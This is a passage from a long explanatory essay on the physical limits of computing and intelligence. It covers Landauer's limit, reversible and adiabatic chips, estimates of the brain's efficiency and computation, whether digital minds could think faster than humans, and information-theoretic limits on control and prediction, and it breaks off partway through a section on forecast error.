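Some limits follow from the laws of physics and others from a particular way of building things. Markov gives an example from chip manufacturing, where machines print circuits with light. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength, and by the usual formula a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not print details finer than about 70 nanometres. Manufacturers still used such lasers for several later generations of chips, down to the one they called 14-nanometre. They did this partly by distorting the pattern on the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, which let them print finer details without breaking the limit on focusing.

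Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The industry once expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz, but they levelled off at 3 to 4. Intel abandoned a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004 because it produced too much heat in too small an area, and manufacturers put several slower processors on each chip instead.

Markov's review finds that the fundamental limits on energy are very loose, that engineers often overcome engineering limits, and that reasonably tight limits of any kind are rare. He advises checking what a limit assumes. The CMOS estimate assumes digital logic, bits stored as charge, memory separate from the processor and, most importantly, a circuit that dissipates the energy of each bit it changes.

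### Computing without erasing

An AND gate returns 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which input produced it. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if every output comes from exactly one input. For example, a gate can take two bits, A and B, and return A together with a bit that shows whether A and B differ. Applying the same gate again restores B. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to such a gate because the gate erases no information.

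A computer could avoid erasing anything by keeping all its intermediate results, but these would soon fill its memory. Landauer considered this idea and gave it up. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved the problem in 1973. In his method, the machine runs the program forwards while keeping a full history, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. The backward run undoes the history step by step instead of erasing it. After adding 3 and 5, for example, the machine is left with the original 3 and 5 and a copy of the 8.

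This takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), and the history still needs a great deal of memory while the program runs. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The machine divides the program into segments, saves a checkpoint after each one, and undoes earlier segments as soon as it no longer needs their checkpoints. In a simple version of this method, a program of 1,024 segments needs only about ten checkpoints at once but takes about 58 times as long as an ordinary computation. Other versions use more memory and take less time.

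Even a perfectly reversible machine must eventually erase some of its memory, because every answer and every new observation fills some of the blank space. But it then uses energy for each result it discards, not for each step of its calculations.

The circuits are also larger. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for designing them, lists overheads such as extra signal lines, unwanted outputs and the work of undoing results. It compares these overheads with the energy saved for each circuit, because the saving may not outweigh them.

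Reversible logic saves little energy if the circuit still dumps its charge at every step. Designers therefore combine it with adiabatic switching, in which the supply voltage rises and falls gradually and the charge flows back to be used again. Charging a wire of resistance R over a time t that is much longer than RC releases heat of about

(RC/t) × CV².

Doubling t halves the heat from each operation. A chip at half speed also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, points out in a FirstPrinciples article that two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power. Using more, slower chips suits AI well because much of its work can run in parallel.

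The buyer has to pay for the second chip, though. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At those prices, doubling the number of chips to halve the power bill would cost $30,000 and save $1,500 over five years. Reversible computing makes more economic sense if chips become much cheaper compared with electricity, or if a site cannot get more power or cooling.

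### How far reversible hardware has come

In August 2025, the company Vaire tested a chip called Ice River. It used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recycling power supply.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors, at 500 megahertz, of 1.41 for the adder on Vaire's Ice River chip and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, the adder saved 29% and the array 44%. The adder's figure is more relevant because only the adder computes anything. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept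 the logic simple. Its second chip is meant to compete on power, speed and size.

A 30% saving covers about 0.15 of the 6.6 orders of magnitude between present chips and Landauer's limit. Outside engineers interviewed by Science News found the result exciting but expected a long wait for mainstream use, because the method is slow and packing in more chips raises the cost. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, also describes the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

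Other recent results come from simulations. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) modelled small adiabatic circuits in a more modern manufacturing process than Ice River's. It identified three remaining sources of loss, one of them previously unreported, and found that at 3 gigahertz the simplest gate was still about as efficient with a realistic power supply as with an ideal one. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) modelled superconducting circuits that recycle about 29/30 of their energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would cut energy use by a factor of 30.

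Experiments have already computed while releasing less energy than Landauer's limit. Markov describes superconducting reversible circuits at 4 kelvin that released less than kT ln 2. The circuits did not appear to scale to large sizes, and he judged them no more practical than other refrigerated circuits. It is still unknown whether anyone can compute below the limit at scale and at a useful speed.

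### Why colder surroundings lower the bill

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, because adding one bit of entropy to colder surroundings takes less heat. At 4 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1/75 of what it is at 300 kelvin.

A refrigerator cannot deliver this 75-fold saving. Even an ideal one needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, so 75 joules end up in the room, which exactly cancels the saving. Cooling a chip may still help in other ways, such as by making it superconducting, but the minimum energy per erasure depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally goes.

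Naturally cold surroundings do lower the minimum. Deep space is at about 3 kelvin, so a computer there could in principle erase roughly 100 times as many bits per joule as one on Earth. It would have to run slowly, because the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A radiator at 30 kelvin gives off 1/10,000 as much heat as it would at 300 kelvin. Each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, so the computer can perform 1/1,000 as many per second. Running cold therefore suits an agent that has little energy but plenty of time.

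The effect of temperature on Landauer's limit hardly matters for present chips. Rubin systems accept coolant at 45°C, which raises the limit by 6% compared with 300 kelvin, but the chips use millions of times more energy than the limit.

### The energy cost of learning

An agent that learns has to change its memory, which also takes a minimum amount of energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) measures learning by how many bits an agent's memory gains about its environment. The agent learns about the environment only through its observations, so it cannot gain more information about the environment than about the observations. An earlier theorem shows that the total entropy the process produces limits how much information the memory can gain about the observations. If the agent keeps reusing the same memory, and the memory's entropy stays the same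 on average, every bit learned releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, this limits the agent to 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

The condition about reusing memory is essential because an agent with a supply of blank memory could copy facts into it with reversible gates and release almost no heat. Somebody else would already have spent the energy needed to blank the memory. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require any comparison with Landauer's limit to include the energy used to prepare the memory.

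Tkachenko reaches a similar result for his elastic networks. Running one slowly takes no energy, but training it takes at least a few kT per parameter, however slowly the training is done. At 3 kT per parameter, training a trillion parameters takes about 10^-8 joules, and the total also grows with the amount of training data.

To show how far real training is from such limits, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger model encodes text at 2.98 bits per token and the smaller at 3.44, a saving of about 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that training the larger model took 4.4 × 10^9 more joules. The extra energy therefore saved about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer benchmark.

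That comparison is only illustrative. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that their figures are "benchmark-relative rather than universal". If they had tested the Pythia models on ten billion tokens, the saving would have been ten times as large and the result would have been 1 bit per joule, although neither model would have learned more. The theoretical measure has the same weakness, because someone has to decide which facts about an environment count. A robot that learns its way round a building gains more bits if the benchmark includes the colour of the walls. The measure can rank two systems tested under identical conditions, but it can't show how much energy intelligence needs in general.

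Larger training runs bring diminishing returns. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute this mainly to how learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses, such as those from moving data and cooling, rather than to learning approaching a physical limit.

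## How close the human brain comes to these limits

The human brain performs far fewer operations per second than physics allows. Lloyd roughly estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations a second, and the usual estimates for the brain are more than 20 orders of magnitude lower. The brain comes closer to the limit in energy efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops, and some writers argue that no practical machine could do the same work on much less.

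### The brain in numbers

Most of the figures below come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, and from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the forum LessWrong.

| Quantity | Estimate | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10–20 watts | Within a factor of about two |
| Volume | 1–1.4 litres | Well measured, varies between people |
| Neurons | 86 billion | Well measured |
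| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 10^14–10^15 | Within a factor of ten |
| Average firing rate | 0.5–0.7 per second | Rough, since cells differ widely |
| Highest firing rate | 100–1,000 per second | Writers differ by a factor of ten |
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres per second | Good for the fastest fibres, but many are far slower |
| Stored information | 59–590 terabytes | Assumes 4.7 bits per synapse |
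| Computation | 10^13–10^17 FLOP per second | Very uncertain |

The last figure is so uncertain because the brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computation would be enough for a machine to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. Multiplication gives the same range if 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each pass on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and imitating each event takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

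Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and unlikely (less than 10%) that more than 10^21 would be needed. Landauer's limit supports an upper bound of about that size, though he didn't consider the argument conclusive. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, so if every FLOP erased at least one bit, the brain could not perform more than that many FLOP per second.

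Later writers have mostly adjusted his number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is efficient, then allows a further two orders of magnitude in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16. It attributes the spread between estimates to which events they count, since including the processing in a neuron's branches and the brain's slower chemical signals adds orders of magnitude.

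*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a much higher range, 10^15 to 10^30, but this is for running a faithful copy of a brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail such a copy needs. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) also gets a much higher range with one of its methods, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18. That method assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, although the average neuron fires less than once a second.

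Signal speeds are much better known. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain, and light covers 300 kilometres in that time. Signals in wires typically travel at half the speed of light, so a machine 150 kilometres wide could pass a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

### Could a digital mind think 10,000 times faster?

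Yudkowsky and Soares base their estimate of 10,000 on the speed of components. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which they say fire at most about 100 times a second. They then suppose that imitating one spike takes 1,000 transistor switches in series, each waiting for the one before. At a billion switches a second, that gives

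10^9 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

They offer this as a point about what is physically possible, not as a prediction of what a detailed simulation of a neuron would need. They allow 1,000 switches only for passing on a spike, not for deciding whether to fire. They would be surprised if that decision needed well over 1,000 switches in series, since biological computation is mostly parallel.

The argument holds even with large errors in serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. If deciding to fire took another 9,000 switches, the advantage would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. If the right comparison is with neurons firing 1,000 times a second, as Cannell says, it would fall further, to 100. But a brain step may well take longer than a millisecond. Cannell notes that people recognise a complex scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a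 hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each.

Memory is a bigger problem. NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of main memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes 24 milliseconds. About 740 of these chips could store the brain's 59 terabytes (the low estimate), but they could run through the whole network only about 40 times a second, compared with the brain's 100 steps a second. Skipping the connections of silent neurons would help, as would running a mind that needs less stored information than a brain.

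Dividing the network among more chips leaves each one with less to read. With about 700,000 chips, the whole network would fit in the small, fast memories next to the processors. But if a brain takes 100 steps a second, a mind 10,000 times faster has to complete a step every microsecond, and the chips must exchange results within that time. A message between machines in a data centre often takes longer than that. A brain-sized network on present chips would therefore probably fall well short of 10,000 times human speed.

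Special hardware with the connections built into its circuits would avoid most of this traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a device but say it couldn't learn, because its rules would be fixed.

Thinking 10,000 times faster than a human would need a large but available amount of power. At the brain's efficiency, it would take 200 kilowatts. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, a Rubin data centre could reach 10,000 times that rate with 1.4 megawatts. If the brain performs 10^17, the data centre would need 140 megawatts, more than the 100 megawatts the whole site uses.

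### The case that the brain is nearly optimal

Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with the same power, size and experience. If so, AI would match the brain's efficiency only when conventional hardware had little room left to improve, which would make a sudden leap far beyond human ability less likely.

He starts from Landauer's limit, about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature, and adds energy requirements that he believes a practical machine must meet. The first is for reliability. He calculates that an error rate of 1% takes 0.1 electronvolts, and very reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt.

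Multiplication also takes energy. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of charged particles. The number of particles varies randomly, so a precise result needs many of them. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000, which is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane at a real synapse. He estimates that multiplication across all the brain's synapses needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

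The brain's wiring needs about as much power again. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes a signal uses at least one bit's worth of energy in each tile. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), roughly what wires in real chips use. For the brain's wiring, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

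He also thinks the brain is slow for a good reason. With a fixed amount of power, a larger memory has to run more slowly, and a mind that learns from decades of experience needs a large memory. A brain-like machine that used 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. At 10 megawatts, a machine the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

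In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell adds that more chips would give more minds, but not faster ones. About 1,000 graphics chips could hold a brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed, because each number fetched from memory can serve many copies at once. A million chips would run a million copies. He does not discuss dividing one copy among more chips, which could speed it up until communication between the chips became too slow.

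Cannell limits his claim to skills that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He accepts that the brain is probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he doesn't consider the efficiency of the methods people learn, such as those for discovering new physics.

### Replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes each of the added energy requirements. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue. Discarding two 8-bit inputs takes at least 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version, although real digital multipliers also discard many intermediate bits. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space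 carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they change, and he agreed that he should say so more carefully. That is a much weaker claim, and it depends on whether engineers can make reversible logic, superconducting wires or some other alternative practical, a question that thermodynamics doesn't settle.

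The physicist Steven Byrnes disputes the wiring figure even for ordinary metal wires. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* points out that a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Losses grow with the square of the voltage, so the wires waste nearly a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes suggests using switches that work at lower voltages, or tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor. He considers a millionfold reduction very hard but not impossible, and doesn't expect it soon.

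Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS estimate, proposed testing Cannell's figure on a real cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the results of a contest to check the essay, includes such a calculation, in which a 100-metre coaxial cable loses only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. A fundamental limit would apply to the cable too, even though it is far too thick for a chip. The organiser, a self-described layman, had once given a talk sympathetic to Cannell's view. After the contest he thought the tile model was probably invalid, but he still found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible.

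The criticism largely doesn't affect Cannell's view of ordinary chips. He estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, and the CMOS estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves present chips room to improve by a little over two orders of magnitude. Whether chips at that limit would beat the brain depends on how much the brain computes.

| | 8-bit FLOP per joule |
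|---|---|
| Brain, if it performs 10^13 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^11 |
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Brain, if 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Typical CMOS limit | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Brain, if 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit, at 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain is about seven times as efficient as the newest chips, and CMOS could eventually be 24 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP a second, CMOS may never match its efficiency. In either case, the brain is thousands to hundreds of thousands of times less efficient than the rough Landauer figure allows. In learning, a synapse uses about 5 × 10^6 kT to acquire one bit, some seven million times Landauer's limit, according to *Information thermodynamics* (2024).

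### Efficiency and total capability

A machine can be powerful without being efficient. One commenter on Cannell's essay compares birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly further per calorie, but an airliner can burn enough fuel to cross an ocean much faster. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Even if its hardware were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, it could perform 5,000 times as much computation as one brain.

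Electricity is cheap compared with skilled work, and Cannell himself says that human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine using a million times the brain's power would need about $18 million of electricity a year, and many organisations would pay that for a mind that could do what no human team can.

Efficiency matters much more for how many such minds the world could support. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that 5 terawatts, which it estimates is more than the world's power output, would run 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. At 20 watts each, the same supply would run 250 billion.

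The comparison also depends on the task. A person speaking 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on common chips need no more than that and often less. They do this by batching, or answering many users at once, so that each number read from memory is used in more calculations. With only a few users, the energy per word rises sharply. The brain is efficient while following a single train of thought, and it learns with far less energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a language model with 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

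### Why brains are not bigger or faster

The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body needs at rest. In newborns it uses 65%. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes why adding neurons would take a lot of energy. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, so they need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. Signals then take longer to arrive unless the axons also become thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster.

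Thicker fibres also take up space. If the bundle connecting the two halves of a larger brain grew enough to keep them as well connected as in a smaller one, it would push them apart and lengthen the distances it had to cover. Large brains instead divide into specialised regions with relatively few long connections between them.

Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances, but their signals depend on ion channels, protein valves that heat can open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening at random has little effect, but in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

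Birth may also limit brain size, since a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. A machine wouldn't face this limit, which is unrelated to the physics of thinking. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked on the axon calculations, expects diminishing returns from larger brains and doubts that there is a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

Evolution has eased some of these constraints. Primate neurons grow very little as brains get larger, so they stay closely packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms instead of 1.4. But evolution can only modify existing parts, while an engineer can replace a nerve fibre with a wire.

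Human brains all use roughly the same amount of power, but people differ greatly in what they can do, and some of the difference may come from wiring. In a 2009 study, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs. In another study, of 29 people, those with more direct and faster communication between brain areas had better working memory. Both results are correlations, and the second study is small, but they are evidence that a brain's wiring matters as well as its energy supply.

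Commenters on Cannell's essay take this further, citing the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy. Cannell denies that von Neumann shows this. It is hard to say how many times more productive one mathematician is than another, but the best human minds at least show that the typical brain does less than 20 watts allows. Comparing human brains can't establish how much more 20 watts would allow, because they all have the same kinds of cells and much the same design.

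### Advantages that need no better algorithm

An AI system that thought as well as one skilled person, and no faster, would still have several advantages. Genewein and colleagues expect these to grow as computers improve.

The owner of a digital mind could copy it, including everything it had learned, whereas each new surgeon has to train for years. Copying 59 terabytes, the low estimate of what a brain stores, over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes about 80 minutes. Speech carries about 10 bits a second, so dictating the same amount would take 1.5 million years. Teachers don't need to pass on the state of every synapse, but pupils have to work out for themselves whatever the teacher can't put into words.

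A copy can also pause when there is no work for it, and a backup can replace it if it is lost. Unlike people, who can't move to a better brain, the whole system can move to a better computer when one becomes available.

Memory and bandwidth are easier to expand in a machine than in a brain. The largest memory among the 170 AI chips and systems in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison is 288 gigabytes, about 1/200 of the low estimate for the brain, but engineers can link thousands of these devices. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, while current language models can read several books in seconds and refer back to any part of them.

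Copies can also pool their experience. A thousand copies working for one day gain almost three years of experience between them, and identical systems can share the resulting changes to their weights directly. Despite his doubts about faster thinking, Cannell considers a thousand copies working in parallel almost as good for training as one running a thousand times faster. The gain is smaller when the copies all meet the same situations, and identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues warn that recordings of another agent's actions may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, because they don't show what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

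High bandwidth may even be a drawback for machines. Genewein and colleagues describe machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop rich inner models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little. A machine that can exchange everything has less need to form such abstractions. Training on human writing appears to give machines some of these abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

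## How much an agent must observe to predict and steer events

Copying, speed and bandwidth help an agent use what it knows, but it also has to find out which situation it is in. There is a mathematical limit on how much it can achieve without that knowledge. The limit is simple because bits measure both what an agent observes and how far it narrows the range of outcomes.

### Optimisation in bits

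Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimiser by the size of the target it hits. The method in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) is to rank all possible outcomes by the optimiser's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. If the resulting fraction is f,

optimisation power = log₂(1/f) bits.

Suppose someone wants ten numbered cards in order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is right. Each bit of optimisation halves the number of acceptable arrangements, so sorting the cards takes 21.8 bits. Someone who cares only about the first three cards would accept 5,040 arrangements and needs 9.5 bits.

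Yudkowsky argues that an agent can steer events without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls, by moving uncertainty into details it does not care about. He imagines a switch that will decide whether the world is saved, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, which has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. An agent that cared equally about every detail of the universe, including waste heat, could not optimise at all.

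Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on how likely each outcome would be without an optimiser. It also ignores effort, as commenters on his post point out. A program that generates a million random designs and keeps the best one achieves about 20 bits with no insight. The economist Robin Hanson objects that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence, which he defines as optimising efficiently across many domains.

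The theorem below uses a related quantity, the fall in the entropy of whatever the agent acts on. Entropy measures how tightly the outcomes cluster, but not whether they cluster around a good one. A faulty thermostat that reliably holds a house at 40°C reduces entropy as much as one that holds it at 20°C. An agent that wants one particular outcome every time must reduce entropy to succeed, but doing so doesn't guarantee success.

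### What an observed bit is worth

Engineers call a controller open-loop if it acts without looking, like a heater on a timer, and closed-loop if it responds to what it observes, like a thermostat. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out how much the second kind can gain over the first. (This is the same Seth Lloyd who calculated the limits of a one-kilogram computer.)

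Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action it chooses. H(X) is the entropy of X, so the controller reduces entropy by ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state. For a timer it is zero. The theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any blind action can achieve.

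In the simplest example, a system is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller can't see the state, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whichever action it takes. If it sees the state, it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the system always ends up at 0. It has then observed one bit and removed one bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows. If the controller could also set the system to 0 whatever its previous value, it would not need to observe the state. ΔH_open would then be one bit, although resetting the system would erase information and so release heat.

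Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), also consider a faulty sensor. If the sensor misreads the state 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits of information. The controller then leaves the system in the wrong state 10% of the time, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The controller has therefore removed 0.53 bits, which is again the limit.

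Information can also fail to improve control. Suppose the same sensor observes a system that is already 0 in 90% of cases. The sensor now supplies 0.21 bits, but when it reads 1, the true state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the controller does just as well by ignoring the sensor.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof groups all the possible cases by the action the controller takes.

1. Within one group, the controller does the same thing whatever the state. It is therefore acting blind, though on a narrower range of starting states, and the entropy in that group can't fall by more than ΔH_open.
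2. Averaging over the groups gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. The bar means "given", so H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the starting state that remains for someone who knows the action.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Combining these steps, H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information, which gives the theorem.

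This argument uses only probability theory, so it would hold under any laws of physics. But each group in step 1 has its own range of starting states, so ΔH_open must be the best blind result from any starting point, not just from the agent's actual situation.

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, uses a game to show why this matters. A computer picks a secret string of five bits and the agent tries to guess it. The computer prints 00000 if the guess is correct and one of the other 31 strings at random if it is wrong. Suppose the agent knows that the secret is one of two strings. If it guesses straight away, it will be wrong half the time, and the uncertainty rises from 1 bit about the secret to about 3.5 bits about the printed string. If it first observes one bit that settles which string is right, it can guess correctly and be certain that the computer will print 00000, so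 observing one bit lowers the final uncertainty by about 3.5 bits.

The theorem still holds, because a blind agent facing a single known string would always guess correctly, which makes ΔH_open zero. The agent that looked removed one bit, which is within the limit. But the common summary of the theorem, that one bit of observation gives at most one bit of control, can be badly wrong when the agent is compared with a blind agent in the same situation.

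The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much an agent observed. In another version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the secret string unchanged, and an agent that observes nothing can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. An agent that sees four of the five bits reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction 1.17 bits larger than that maximum. An onlooker can therefore conclude that the agent observed at least 1.17 bits, although it actually observed 4.

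### How 50 bits can unlock a million

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how many extra bits of optimisation an agent can gain from one bit of observation. He conjectured that the answer was one, but then found a counterexample. He measured optimisation by how much of the outcome the agent can choose, rather than by how far the entropy falls.

Suppose a computer accepts a message of a million bits from anyone who enters the right 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password has about one chance in 10^15 of being right, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password controls all million bits, or 20,000 for each bit it observed.

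This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. If the password were always the same, even a blind agent could enter it and control the message, so the million bits are already part of the theorem's ΔH_open term. But the theorem is almost no help in estimating how much control an agent gains by learning the password.

An observed bit can be extremely valuable where a small input already has a large effect, as with locks, switches and bank accounts, though somebody usually had to build these first. Knowledge of general laws can be just as valuable because it can be reused. A chemist who learns which catalyst makes ammonia can use that fact in every ammonia factory, unlike the temperature of a single tank. So a limit on how much an agent can observe doesn't translate into a limit on how much it can achieve.

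*Proof Explained* lists several questions the theorem leaves open. Nobody has to reduce entropy for its own sake, so a version for agents that pursue another measure of success would be more useful. The theorem also covers only a single action, and it counts information about the system's state but not about how the system responds.

When a controller measures and acts repeatedly, only the new information in each measurement counts. A thermometer reading taken a second after the last one mostly repeats it. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) describes how to subtract this overlap. It also reviews results on microscopic ratchets, in which a controller switches a force on and off so that randomly jiggling particles drift one way. The limit on the extra power the controller can gain is proportional to the information in each measurement, but the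 limit on the extra flow of particles grows only with the square root of that information. Cutting the information to a quarter therefore only halves the limit on extra flow. How much a bit helps depends on what the controller is meant to improve. Cao and Feito found that a general theory connecting information to performance was still missing.

### Why nobody can predict a game of pinball

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that no real agent could come close to this, however intelligent. Their essay introduces an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, into tasks that are too hard for anyone to do well.

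The argument relies mainly on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Some uncertainty is always present at the start, because instruments have limited precision, calculations involve rounding, and outside forces disturb the system. Quantum mechanics also sets a minimum uncertainty that no instrument can remove.

A rough calculation for pinball, one of the investigation's examples, shows how quickly a prediction fails. Suppose the radii of the ball and a pin add up to 2 centimetres, and the ball travels 4 centimetres between pins. If the ball hits a pin slightly to one side of the expected point, the curved surface sends it off at a different angle, and by the next pin the error is about five times as large.

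At that rate, an error the width of an atom (10^-10 metres) grows to more than 2 centimetres in 12 bounces, which is too large to predict which pin the ball will hit. Measuring the ball's position 100,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atomic nucleus, would extend the prediction by only about seven bounces. For a ball weighing 80 grams, quantum uncertainty limits the precision to roughly 10^-17 metres, so the prediction would fail after about 22 bounces even with perfect instruments and unlimited computing power.

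Good pinball players don't need such predictions because, as a commenter on the essay points out, they keep the ball where they can control it and away from the parts of the table where its path is most chaotic. This works because they can hit the ball again every few seconds and choose a safer shot. The strategy would not help someone who had to bet on the ball's position after 30 bounces without touching the machine.

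Another commenter accepts that a superintelligence would not be omniscient but argues that we can infer little from this about how far it could exceed humans. He imagines an AI that could do everything 10 trillion unusually capable people could do together, each working at 100 times human speed. This AI would still lose track of the pinball, but it would far surpass humanity at most things people care about.

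### Why better measurements buy so little time

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every day. If the error starts at ε and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = log₂(Δ/ε) days.

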